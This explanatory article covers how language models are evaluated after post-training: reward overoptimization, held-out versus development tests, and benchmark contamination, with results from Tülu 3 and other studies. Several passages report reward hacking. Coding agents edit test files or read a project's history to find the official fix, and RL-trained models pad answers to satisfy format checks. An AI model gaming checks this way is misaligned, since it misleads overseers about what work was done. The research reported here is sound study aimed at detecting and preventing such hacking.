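# How to evaluate a language model after post-training: held-out tests and the limits of single scores

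## What is post-training, and what are its evaluations for?

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining. It turns a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, or into an agent that uses tools to carry out longer tasks. Developers test the model throughout because training that improves one ability can damage another, and the metric they are optimizing may not reflect the damage.

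In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of language and knowledge but can only continue the text it is given. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained version gives the name and the dates of the presidency, then stops.

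### The stages

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers written by people or stronger models, and train the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This teaches the model the form of a reply, but much less about which of two plausible replies is better, since each example contains only one reply.

In preference tuning, a human or AI annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The rejected answer mentions only that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff".

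Developers can train on such pairs in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a reward model, a second language model that learns to give any answer a numerical score. Its training assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the annotators' choices. Then the main model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

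Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the stored pairs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, measuring each answer's probability relative to the one the starting model gave it. DPO takes much less compute than full reinforcement learning, and Lambert estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the results.

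Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the standard stages. It works like RLHF, except that a program replaces the reward model. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final number with the known solution. For a prompt with a requirement of exactly three paragraphs, it counts the paragraphs. RLVR therefore suits tasks where software can check the result, and is of little use for qualities it can't check, such as whether a condolence letter has the right tone.

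### Tülu 3, a recipe in public

Most developers publish little about how they carry out these stages. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe an exception. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, took Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters through all three stages. It released the training data, the code, the tests and the model as it stood after each stage, and revised the report in 2025. Anyone can therefore see what went in at each step and what happened to the scores. For the smallest model, the stages looked like this:

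| Stage | Training data | What training makes more probable | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 939,000 prompts with answers | the example answers | 32 GPUs for 6 hours |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | about 271,000 pairs of answers | the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one | 8 GPUs for 10 hours |
| RLVR | about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers | answers that pass the check | 8 GPUs for 65 hours |

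Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instead of human annotators to judge the answers in the middle row. It rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one. The team also tried reinforcement learning against a reward model. In a comparison without much tuning, it scored slightly lower on average than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO.

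Tülu 3's scores are out of date. It compares its models with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer systems surpassed long ago, and several of its benchmarks no longer separate good models from one another. The paper is still useful because it shows which training stage changed which scores and how the developers responded.

### What the training maximises

The reinforcement-learning stages share one objective. Training looks for the model π that maximises

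E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model writes to it, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before the stage began.

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the model's own answers. The score r comes from the reward model in RLHF and from the checking program in RLVR. In Tülu 3, that program gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This term pushes the model towards whatever answers score well.

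The second term is a penalty for change. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. To compute it, researchers take many answers from the new model, subtract the logarithm of each answer's probability under the starting model from the logarithm of its probability under the new one, and average the differences. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. In *Q&A 2* of the course, Lambert acknowledges that KL divergence is not a true distance, because it differs depending on the direction in which the two models are compared, but post-training teams use it as shorthand for how much a model has changed.

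The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose training has made one answer ten times as probable as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so at β = 0.05, the value used for the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the penalty for that answer is about 0.12, against a possible reward of 10. Raising β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase reward.

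DPO aims for the same optimum but replaces the learned score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Training raises this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Plain supervised fine-tuning has no reward or KL penalty and makes the example answers more likely.

The training objective covers a model's knowledge of history, its code and its refusals only so far as the reward happens to depend on them. The penalty protects them indirectly at best, because it discourages all change, good or bad, and only on the prompts in the training set. The reward is also a proxy for what the developer wants, and optimizing it too hard can make the model worse (overoptimization). So developers need information from outside the objective.

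### What evaluations decide

A training project produces many checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. In *Lecture 12*, Lambert says every post-training decision rests on benchmark numbers, from the mix of data to which checkpoint to release. Tülu 3 has examples of most of these decisions.

The first use of evaluations is to choose training data. When Lambert and colleagues removed the maths examples from supervised fine-tuning, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1, and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 31.5 to 23.5. The team therefore kept the examples. They dropped synthetic preference pairs for maths and for code because these didn't raise the targeted scores and slightly lowered the average.

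Training settings can matter more than the choice of method. One early checkpoint averaged 55.7 across the test suite. Training it on a single preference dataset, with a version of DPO that corrects for answer length, raised the average to 57.3 under one combination of β and number of passes through the data, and lowered it to 46.8 under another. A developer who tried only the second combination and released the model without testing it would not have known that training had made it worse.

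During the RLVR runs, the team evaluated a checkpoint every 100 training steps (every 40 for the 70-billion-parameter model). For the 8-billion-parameter model, it kept the checkpoint that did best overall on MATH and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Hugging Face's guide *What is model evaluation about?* recommends testing during training for another purpose, to catch a model that has begun to regress, or get worse at something it could do before.

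Choosing among checkpoints only requires ranking them, and the top-ranked checkpoint may still be bad. Before releasing it, a developer also has to determine whether it is good enough for its users and whether it has lost anything they relied on.

### Preference, general capability and safety

Tests of post-trained models fall into three families, according to what counts as a good result.

Preference evaluations measure which of two answers people would rather have. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, includes a prompt of the kind they use, "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room, and the other is a formatted plan with headings, numbered steps and a rule to remember. No answer key can settle which is better, so the choice is made by a person or by a judge model, a language model that grades or compares answers.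 The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Tülu 3 uses AlpacaEval 2, which compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for the advantage that longer answers have.

General capability evaluations check whether an answer is correct or whether code runs. Lambert quotes a question about US GDP per head in 1850 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. He calls this "Internet trivia more than intelligence", though it was a good enough measure of what models had learned in pretraining. Ten of the twelve scores in Tülu 3's main suite come from general capability evaluations, which cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and following precise instructions.

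Safety evaluations test whether a model declines harmful requests and still helps with harmless ones. Lambert mentions the question of how to kill a Linux process, for example. The user wants to stop a running program, and the correct response is to explain how. Refusing because of the word "kill" would be over-refusal. XSTest, one of the six safety tests in Tülu 3, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts, and a classifier decides whether the model complied or refused. The safe prompts are needed because a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks.

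### Training, development and held-out data

In every family, what a score means depends on how the developer has already used the questions. Take this word problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? Suppose a developer has 300 problems like this and divides them into three sets of 100.

The first hundred are training data. The model attempts them, earns reward for correct answers, and changes as a result. The developer saves five checkpoints along the way and tests each on the second hundred. They solve 71, 74, 78, 75 and 73 problems, so the developer chooses the third. These problems are development data because the developer used them to choose a checkpoint, though the model never trained on them. The 78 is probably a little high, because the developer picked that checkpoint for its score, and luck may account for part of it. The developer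 has not used the last hundred for training or selection. The chosen checkpoint solves 75 of them. This held-out score is the fairest of the three estimates of how the model will do on new problems of the same sort.

Tülu 3 uses larger sets from different sources. RLVR used the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. The GSM8K test problems served as a development evaluation, because the team consulted the scores while making choices. A benchmark's official "test set" is no longer held out once developers use its scores to guide their choices. For a held-out maths test, the team used a different benchmark, DeepMind Mathematics, which has 56 categories of question.

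Lambert and colleagues arranged their whole suite this way. They used twelve development scores to guide their work and did not look at the results of seven other benchmarks until the models were finished. Those seven cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction-following, but not safety.

### From chat to agents

Popular tests follow what developers are training for. In Lambert's chronology, the tests of 2022 and 2023 mostly covered chat style and basic knowledge. By 2024 they also covered maths, code, factual accuracy and safety, the mix used in Tülu 3. Harder reasoning problems came next, and by 2026 the leading tests consist of whole pieces of work, such as repairing real software in SWE-bench Verified or doing office tasks in GDPval, which were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. These tests run the model inside a harness, which is the surrounding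 prompts, tools, settings and grading code, and a single task may take hours. Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern agent suite can cost more than $100,000.

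## Why can the training reward not show whether training worked?

The reward almost always goes up during reinforcement learning, because the algorithm changes the model in whatever way raises it. A rising reward shows that the algorithm is working. Whether the model has improved depends on how closely the reward matches what the developer wants, and the match tends to get worse as training goes on.

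Researchers call the training score a proxy reward because it stands in for a true objective, such as how useful people would find the answers, which nobody can compute for millions of training samples. Suppose annotators mostly preferred the longer of two answers because it happened to be more thorough. A reward model fitted to their choices will reward length. Early in training, the assistant's answers become longer and more thorough, and both the reward and the true quality rise. Later the assistant pads its answers, and only the reward rises. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

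### Replacing people with a gold reward model

To see the training reward diverge from true quality, a researcher has to measure true quality many times during training, which is expensive if people do the judging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by simulating the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

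A language model wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's answers against one proxy at a time and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. In a real project, the developer has the proxy score but would have to pay people for the judgments that the gold model provided here.

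They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model writes n answers to each prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is the output. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling a formula gives it directly: log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers comes to about 5.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting model's score:

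Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how soon the improvement reverses. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

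Take a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, and suppose for simplicity that the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, and at d = 5 the whole improvement has gone. The proxy score rises steadily throughout, so a developer who saw only that column would have no reason to stop at 2.5. (With best-of-n sampling, d = 2.5 means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Reaching d = 5 would take some 200 billion, so the last row illustrates the formula and isn't something anyone could run.)

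The logarithm makes the reinforcement-learning curve peak much later, at about d = 55 if the two constants are the same. Reinforcement learning also requires far more KL divergence for a given improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods.

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. Suppose the error is independent of true quality, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer whose proxy score is two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in true quality. Optimizing such a proxy still improves quality, though only half as much as it raises the proxy score. For quality to decline, the proxy's errors must generally get worse as the answers become less like those it was trained on. In the length example, longer answers were better within the training data but stopped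 being better somewhere beyond it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to this effect.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but surprisingly, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments covered only those two sizes.

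The experiment leaves out one source of error, the gap between what annotators choose and what the developer wants. That gap can be large, as OpenAI found when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

### How far a given amount of data will stretch

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They first prove a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons and with a KL budget of K, the improvement in true quality can't exceed

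σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, allowing more optimization raises the limit. Once K passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are good, and further optimization can't raise the limit any more. The sensible KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats more, whether the developer started with a thousand or a million.

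They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The first two are so close that the square root is hard to confirm for that proxy, though it fit the larger proxies better. The pattern also held when simulated noise changed a third of the preference labels.

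This is useful for planning, but it doesn't tell a developer when to stop, because in a real project the developer doesn't know σ or p. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by computing the gold score at every n they tried and taking the highest. They also selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers rather than training a model, and they list policy training and human preferences as future work.

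### Preference training without a reward model

DPO has the same problem even though it uses no separate reward model, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. With lower values of β, which loosen the KL constraint, the best checkpoint came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately and the largest held up best, so size mattered more here than in the gold-model experiment.

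Researchers disagree about whether this is the same phenomenon. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats DPO's decline as ordinary overfitting to a fixed dataset, since DPO has no reward model to exploit. The cause affects the choice of remedy, but a developer can't rely on the training metrics either way. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the trained model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was clearly related to its win rate.

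Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a grid of learning rates and values of β. They rated the results partly by Elo, a score computed from pairwise comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting gained 176 points over the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, enough to win about 73% of comparisons against that checkpoint. The worst settings scored below it.

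They then tested the rule of choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss, which is DPO's own objective computed on pairs left out of training. On a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 the worst, that rule averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on fixed tests of knowledge and skills. For the smallest model, it picked the worst setting for chat. Copying settings from a smaller model is risky too, because the ranking of settings could change sharply between neighbouring model sizes.

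A more accurate judge may not help either. In online DPO, the model keeps writing new pairs of answers and a judge model labels them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models this way, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with a judge of the same size that reasoned before each verdict. The model's Elo rating from the gold-standard judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a model trained with an untuned version of the same 4-billion-parameter judge was rated higher, at 542.

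The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on fixed pairs of stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. Yet training with the judges that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold model was itself fitted to Reddit votes. It agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels on held-out human stories, but its reliability on the trained models' stories is unknown. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test will produce the best writer when used for training.

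### Rewards that a program checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids the errors of a learned reward model because a program checks the answers, so a wrong sum gets no reward however persuasive the response sounds. But the program checks only part of what the developer wants, and sometimes it checks that part badly.

The Tülu 3 runs show the first problem. Lambert and colleagues trained separate 8-billion-parameter models on grade-school maths, competition maths and precise instructions, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. In all three cases, the reward and the score on the matching test rose, but the average over the whole test suite did not reliably rise with them. In further runs on grade-school maths, with β as low as 0.001, the average dropped significantly as the model moved away from its starting point. In one experiment, however, the run with the largest KL divergence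 had the highest average, so KL divergence alone did not reliably indicate a drop either.

Some runs scored 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, compared with 87.6 and 82.4 for the model Ai2 released. Checkpoints from those runs tended to do worse on other tests, but a developer who selected by the targeted scores would have chosen one of them.

In one transcript, the prompt asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs separated by a divider. A model trained with β = 0.1, the strongest penalty in that sweep, replied with the words "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to five, and said nothing about the pen.

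In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took this kind of training further by rewarding Tülu 3's preference-tuned checkpoint for meeting constraints such as word counts and required keywords. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its score on a new set of constraints it hadn't trained on rose from 25.5 to 44.6, so it had learned a real skill. But its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain words in the answer. The model kept repeating the required words in bold instead of working out the price.

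Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the reward for answers that passed the check. They added a point if a general reward model also scored the answer highly and subtracted half a point if it didn't. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFEval score fell to 86.1 and the score on unseen constraints fell to 30. Which of the two models is better depends on how much the developer cares about each ability, which the constraint-checking reward doesn't measure.

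Coding agents can also interfere with the check itself. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to fix software and rewards them when tests pass. Before its developers added defences, agents edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, and read the project's change history, which can reveal the official fix, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. In another 2.5% of cases the grader applied the official fix itself, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. The developers then withheld the tests until grading and hid the history. All of these episodes would have counted as successes in the reward curve, and models that learn such tricks can later misbehave in other settings.

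Finding loopholes before training is also difficult. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined a common procedure in which one language model writes extra tests and another judges whether they block a known cheat. The second model judged that a test blocked the cheat in 61 cases that could be checked by running the code, and it was wrong in 30 of them. It classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one of them was.

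### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

Developers commonly guard against over-optimizing the reward by penalizing KL divergence, stopping training early, or combining several reward models. These precautions help, but each has a setting, and the reward can't show whether that setting is right.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in some of their runs. A stronger penalty led to a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score. This was like stopping training sooner, though they warn that other training settings might change the result. The penalty also doesn't determine how far the model moves. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), the distance that DPO travels first grows and then shrinks as the penalty strength β increases, because a very small β also makes the updates too weak to move the model.

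The right strength, set by β in DPO, depends on how good the feedback is. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) compared DPO runs with perfect, mixed and unreliable feedback. With perfect feedback, models that moved further from their starting point tended to improve more. With unreliable feedback, DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning only if β was large enough. A developer who doesn't know how reliable the feedback is has to try several values of β and test the results.

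Early stopping requires a measure for deciding when to stop, and for DPO, the loss on held-out pairs can be a poor guide. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), higher held-out loss went with better win rates, and stopping at the lowest loss selected an inferior checkpoint. The paper concludes that early stopping "is not an option" because developers can't monitor the win rate during training. That seems too strong, since a team can save checkpoints and have a judge model compare their answers, at some cost. The team would then be using an evaluation outside the training objective to decide when to stop.

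Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a check that takes fewer resources. The developer splits the preference data in half, trains a reward model on each half, and optimizes the language model against only one of them. If the two reward models' scores diverge, the language model has begun to exploit quirks of the reward model it trained on. However, both halves come from the same annotators, so a bias they share, such as a liking for long answers, raises both scores.

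Ensembles have a similar limit. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can combine the scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, so that an answer needs a good score from every model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for this approach in the gold-model setting. It works best when the reward models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same comparisons will share some. The developer also has to decide how many models to use and how much weight to give their disagreements.

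Another option is to replace the reward model during training with one fitted to fresh preferences. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, doing this in k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Replacing the reward model does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from noise.

The developer can also pay for a better grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two models as graders of medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Training with the stronger grader produced less exploitation. Even so, throughout training, the grader credited the model with newly meeting some criteria that the panel judged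 it had not met. These counted as improvements in the reward, and the errors could be detected only from the panel's separate scores.

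## What makes an evaluation held out, and how does it stop being so?

Whether an evaluation is held out depends on how the developer has used it, which cannot be determined from the questions alone. Once someone uses a held-out test's scores to choose a checkpoint, the test becomes a development evaluation.

A test can stop being held out in three ways. Its questions, or close copies of them, may get into the training data. The developer may write new training data that resembles the test without copying any question. Or the developer may train many versions of the model and keep the one that scores best on the test. Even careful teams do this last one, and the resulting error is easy to calculate.

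### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each would average 80 on some test if the developer could run it endlessly. Any single run gives a slightly different number, because the model samples its answers at random. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the highest of the 20 results will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

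1.87 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 points

The winner scores about 81.7, but the developer has gained nothing. With 5 checkpoints the inflation would be about 1.0 point, and with 100 about 2.3. The 0.9 figure is realistic. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a later family of open models from Ai2, gives 0.88 for IFEval, measured by running it three times on each of 14 models.

Usually some checkpoints really are better than others. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the top result will be about 2.4 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead will be real. So choosing by score still makes sense, but the winning score overstates the gain.

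Running the winner again with fresh samples removes the luck of sampling. It doesn't remove an advantage that the checkpoint has only on these particular questions, and for that the developer needs new ones. A real project also makes dozens of such choices, about data, settings and checkpoints, and nobody can add up the inflation exactly. (Public leaderboards have the same problem if a developer can test several private versions and publish only the best.)

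### Searching the training data for copies

Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data by searching the data for matches and deleting them, which is called decontamination. The usual method compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used runs of eight tokens for Olmo 3's post-training data. They removed a training example if it contained at least half of the runs in a test question, and ignored matches on stock phrases and on strings of mathematical symbols.

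This catches verbatim copies but can miss copies with small changes. Take the cafeteria problem again: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?" If we count words instead of tokens, the problem has 19 words and so 12 runs of eight. If a training example has "soup" in place of "lunch", only four of the 12 runs, a third, still match. The example therefore stays in the training data, with the same numbers and answer.

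Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task as a test question in other words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to find the training examples closest to each question. A judge model then decided which of these were duplicates.

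Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of a set of CodeForces programming-contest problems. When tested on these duplicates, the best of several developers' published filters removed 6.5% of the CodeForces ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% of those and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. An n-gram search can catch exact copies, so this was a mistake rather than a limit of the method. The Olmo team has since corrected it. Outsiders could find the copies only because Ai2 publishes its data.

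Whether semantic duplicates count as a leak is debatable. One of the MBPP examples is a function that flattens a nested list. Many programmers have written one, and a model that learns it has learned something useful. To test how far such learning extends, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the half the model had never seen in any form. Accuracy stayed near 28% on TrueDetective, a different set of mystery puzzles, but that is close to guessing, so TrueDetective might not have detected a real improvement. Training on rewritten MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so that learning did carry over.

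A more realistic experiment replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewritten MuSR questions, to match the paper's estimate of the rate of duplicates for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse.

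When a developer splits one benchmark in two, the second half is therefore a fair test only of more questions of the same kind. A gain on it may not extend to another test of the same skill, so a benchmark from a different source is a stricter check.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough search of the post-training data for two NVIDIA models. After an automatic shortlist, a judge model separated contamination, such as paraphrases and leaked answers or methods, from harmless similarity of style. The developers removed 20,671 examples, only about 0.09% of the data, but these matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks checked. They warn that contamination can also lead to a worse final model, because they use the same benchmarks to choose a checkpoint, and one that has memorized more of the test can outscore one that reasons better.

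### What Tülu 3's unseen tests showed

The seven benchmarks that the Tülu 3 team had set aside allowed it to measure its own overfitting. It had even settled the prompts and answer-checking rules for these tests with the help of older models. Lambert and colleagues then compared one development test with one unseen test for each skill. The table gives the change in points between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the final model:

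| Skill | Development test | 8B | 70B | Unseen test | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.3 | +4.2 | GPQA | +3.8 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | −1.9 | −0.7 | AGIEval | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| Maths | MATH | +12.2 | +9.3 | DeepMind Mathematics | +3.1 | +0.1 |
| Coding | HumanEval | −2.3 | −0.5 | BigCodeBench | −4.1 | +9.4 |
| Instruction-following | IFEval | +9.6 | +1.1 | IFEval-OOD | +6.7 | +1.0 |
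| Average | | +3.9 | +2.6 | | +2.5 | +3.4 |

The researchers concluded from the averages that their training generalizes well, and both models improved on both kinds of test. They also say that preference tuning and reinforcement learning improved reasoning and coding on the unseen tests even though the development scores fell. For coding, that is true only of the larger model. The smaller one dropped from 11.5 to 7.4 on BigCodeBench, a difference of only six problems in the 148-problem version they used.

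Maths is the clearest case of overfitting. The 70-billion-parameter model gained more than nine points on MATH and almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues think the main reason is the answer format. MATH often requires LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, but DeepMind Mathematics does not. Their models used LaTeX anyway, which often disrupted the reasoning and prevented the grading program from finding the answer.

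The two tests also differed in how well their graders suited the models. While developing Tülu 3, the team noticed that models often didn't follow MATH's answer format, so they gave the grader three ways to find an answer, which sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points. The DeepMind Mathematics grader had no such adjustment for how Tülu 3 formats its answers. Some of the gap therefore reflects the grading and not the models' maths, but nobody has measured how much. Writing LaTeX where nobody asked for it is still a fault in a model, though a smaller one than being bad at maths.

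The team also used the unseen tests to check its choice of fine-tuning data. Adding the maths examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 8.0 points on MATH and by 9.0 points on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen test. Scores on the two tests can therefore rise together when a model learns a skill that both require.

The persona data gave a very different result. A language model wrote these prompts and answers from the point of view of many invented people, to teach precise instruction-following, maths and coding. Adding them raised the IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8, while the score on IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution") went from 18.0 to 17.6. IFEval-OOD is the same kind of test with 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

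The persona data mostly improved the model on the kinds of instruction in IFEval, since its IFEval score rose by 19 points while its IFEval-OOD score didn't change. A low IFEval-OOD score alone would not be worrying, because the constraints in that test may be harder. But the model was able to score higher on it, and later training stages raised its score to 24.3. With only IFEval to go by, the developers would have concluded that the persona data had made the model much better at following precise instructions in general.

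Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their data choices generalized on average but overfitted to the development tests in instruction-following, and to some extent in knowledge and reasoning. Even the average gains on the unseen tests were small. The final data mix scored 29.9, compared with 29.4 without the persona data and 29.7 without the safety data. On the development tests, the persona data alone added 4.3 points.

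### Scores that rise under random rewards

Ai2 can search its own pretraining data, but a team that starts from someone else's base model usually can't. In 2025, a result from Shao and colleagues made this a serious worry for research on reinforcement learning. They trained Alibaba's open Qwen models with rewards, some of them random, that carried no useful information about whether an answer was right. The models' scores on maths benchmarks still rose.

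Contamination is one explanation for a higher score after further training. If the pretraining data included the test questions and their solutions, further training may make the model more likely to produce the memorized answers, whatever the reward is. The higher score would then reflect better recall of the test.

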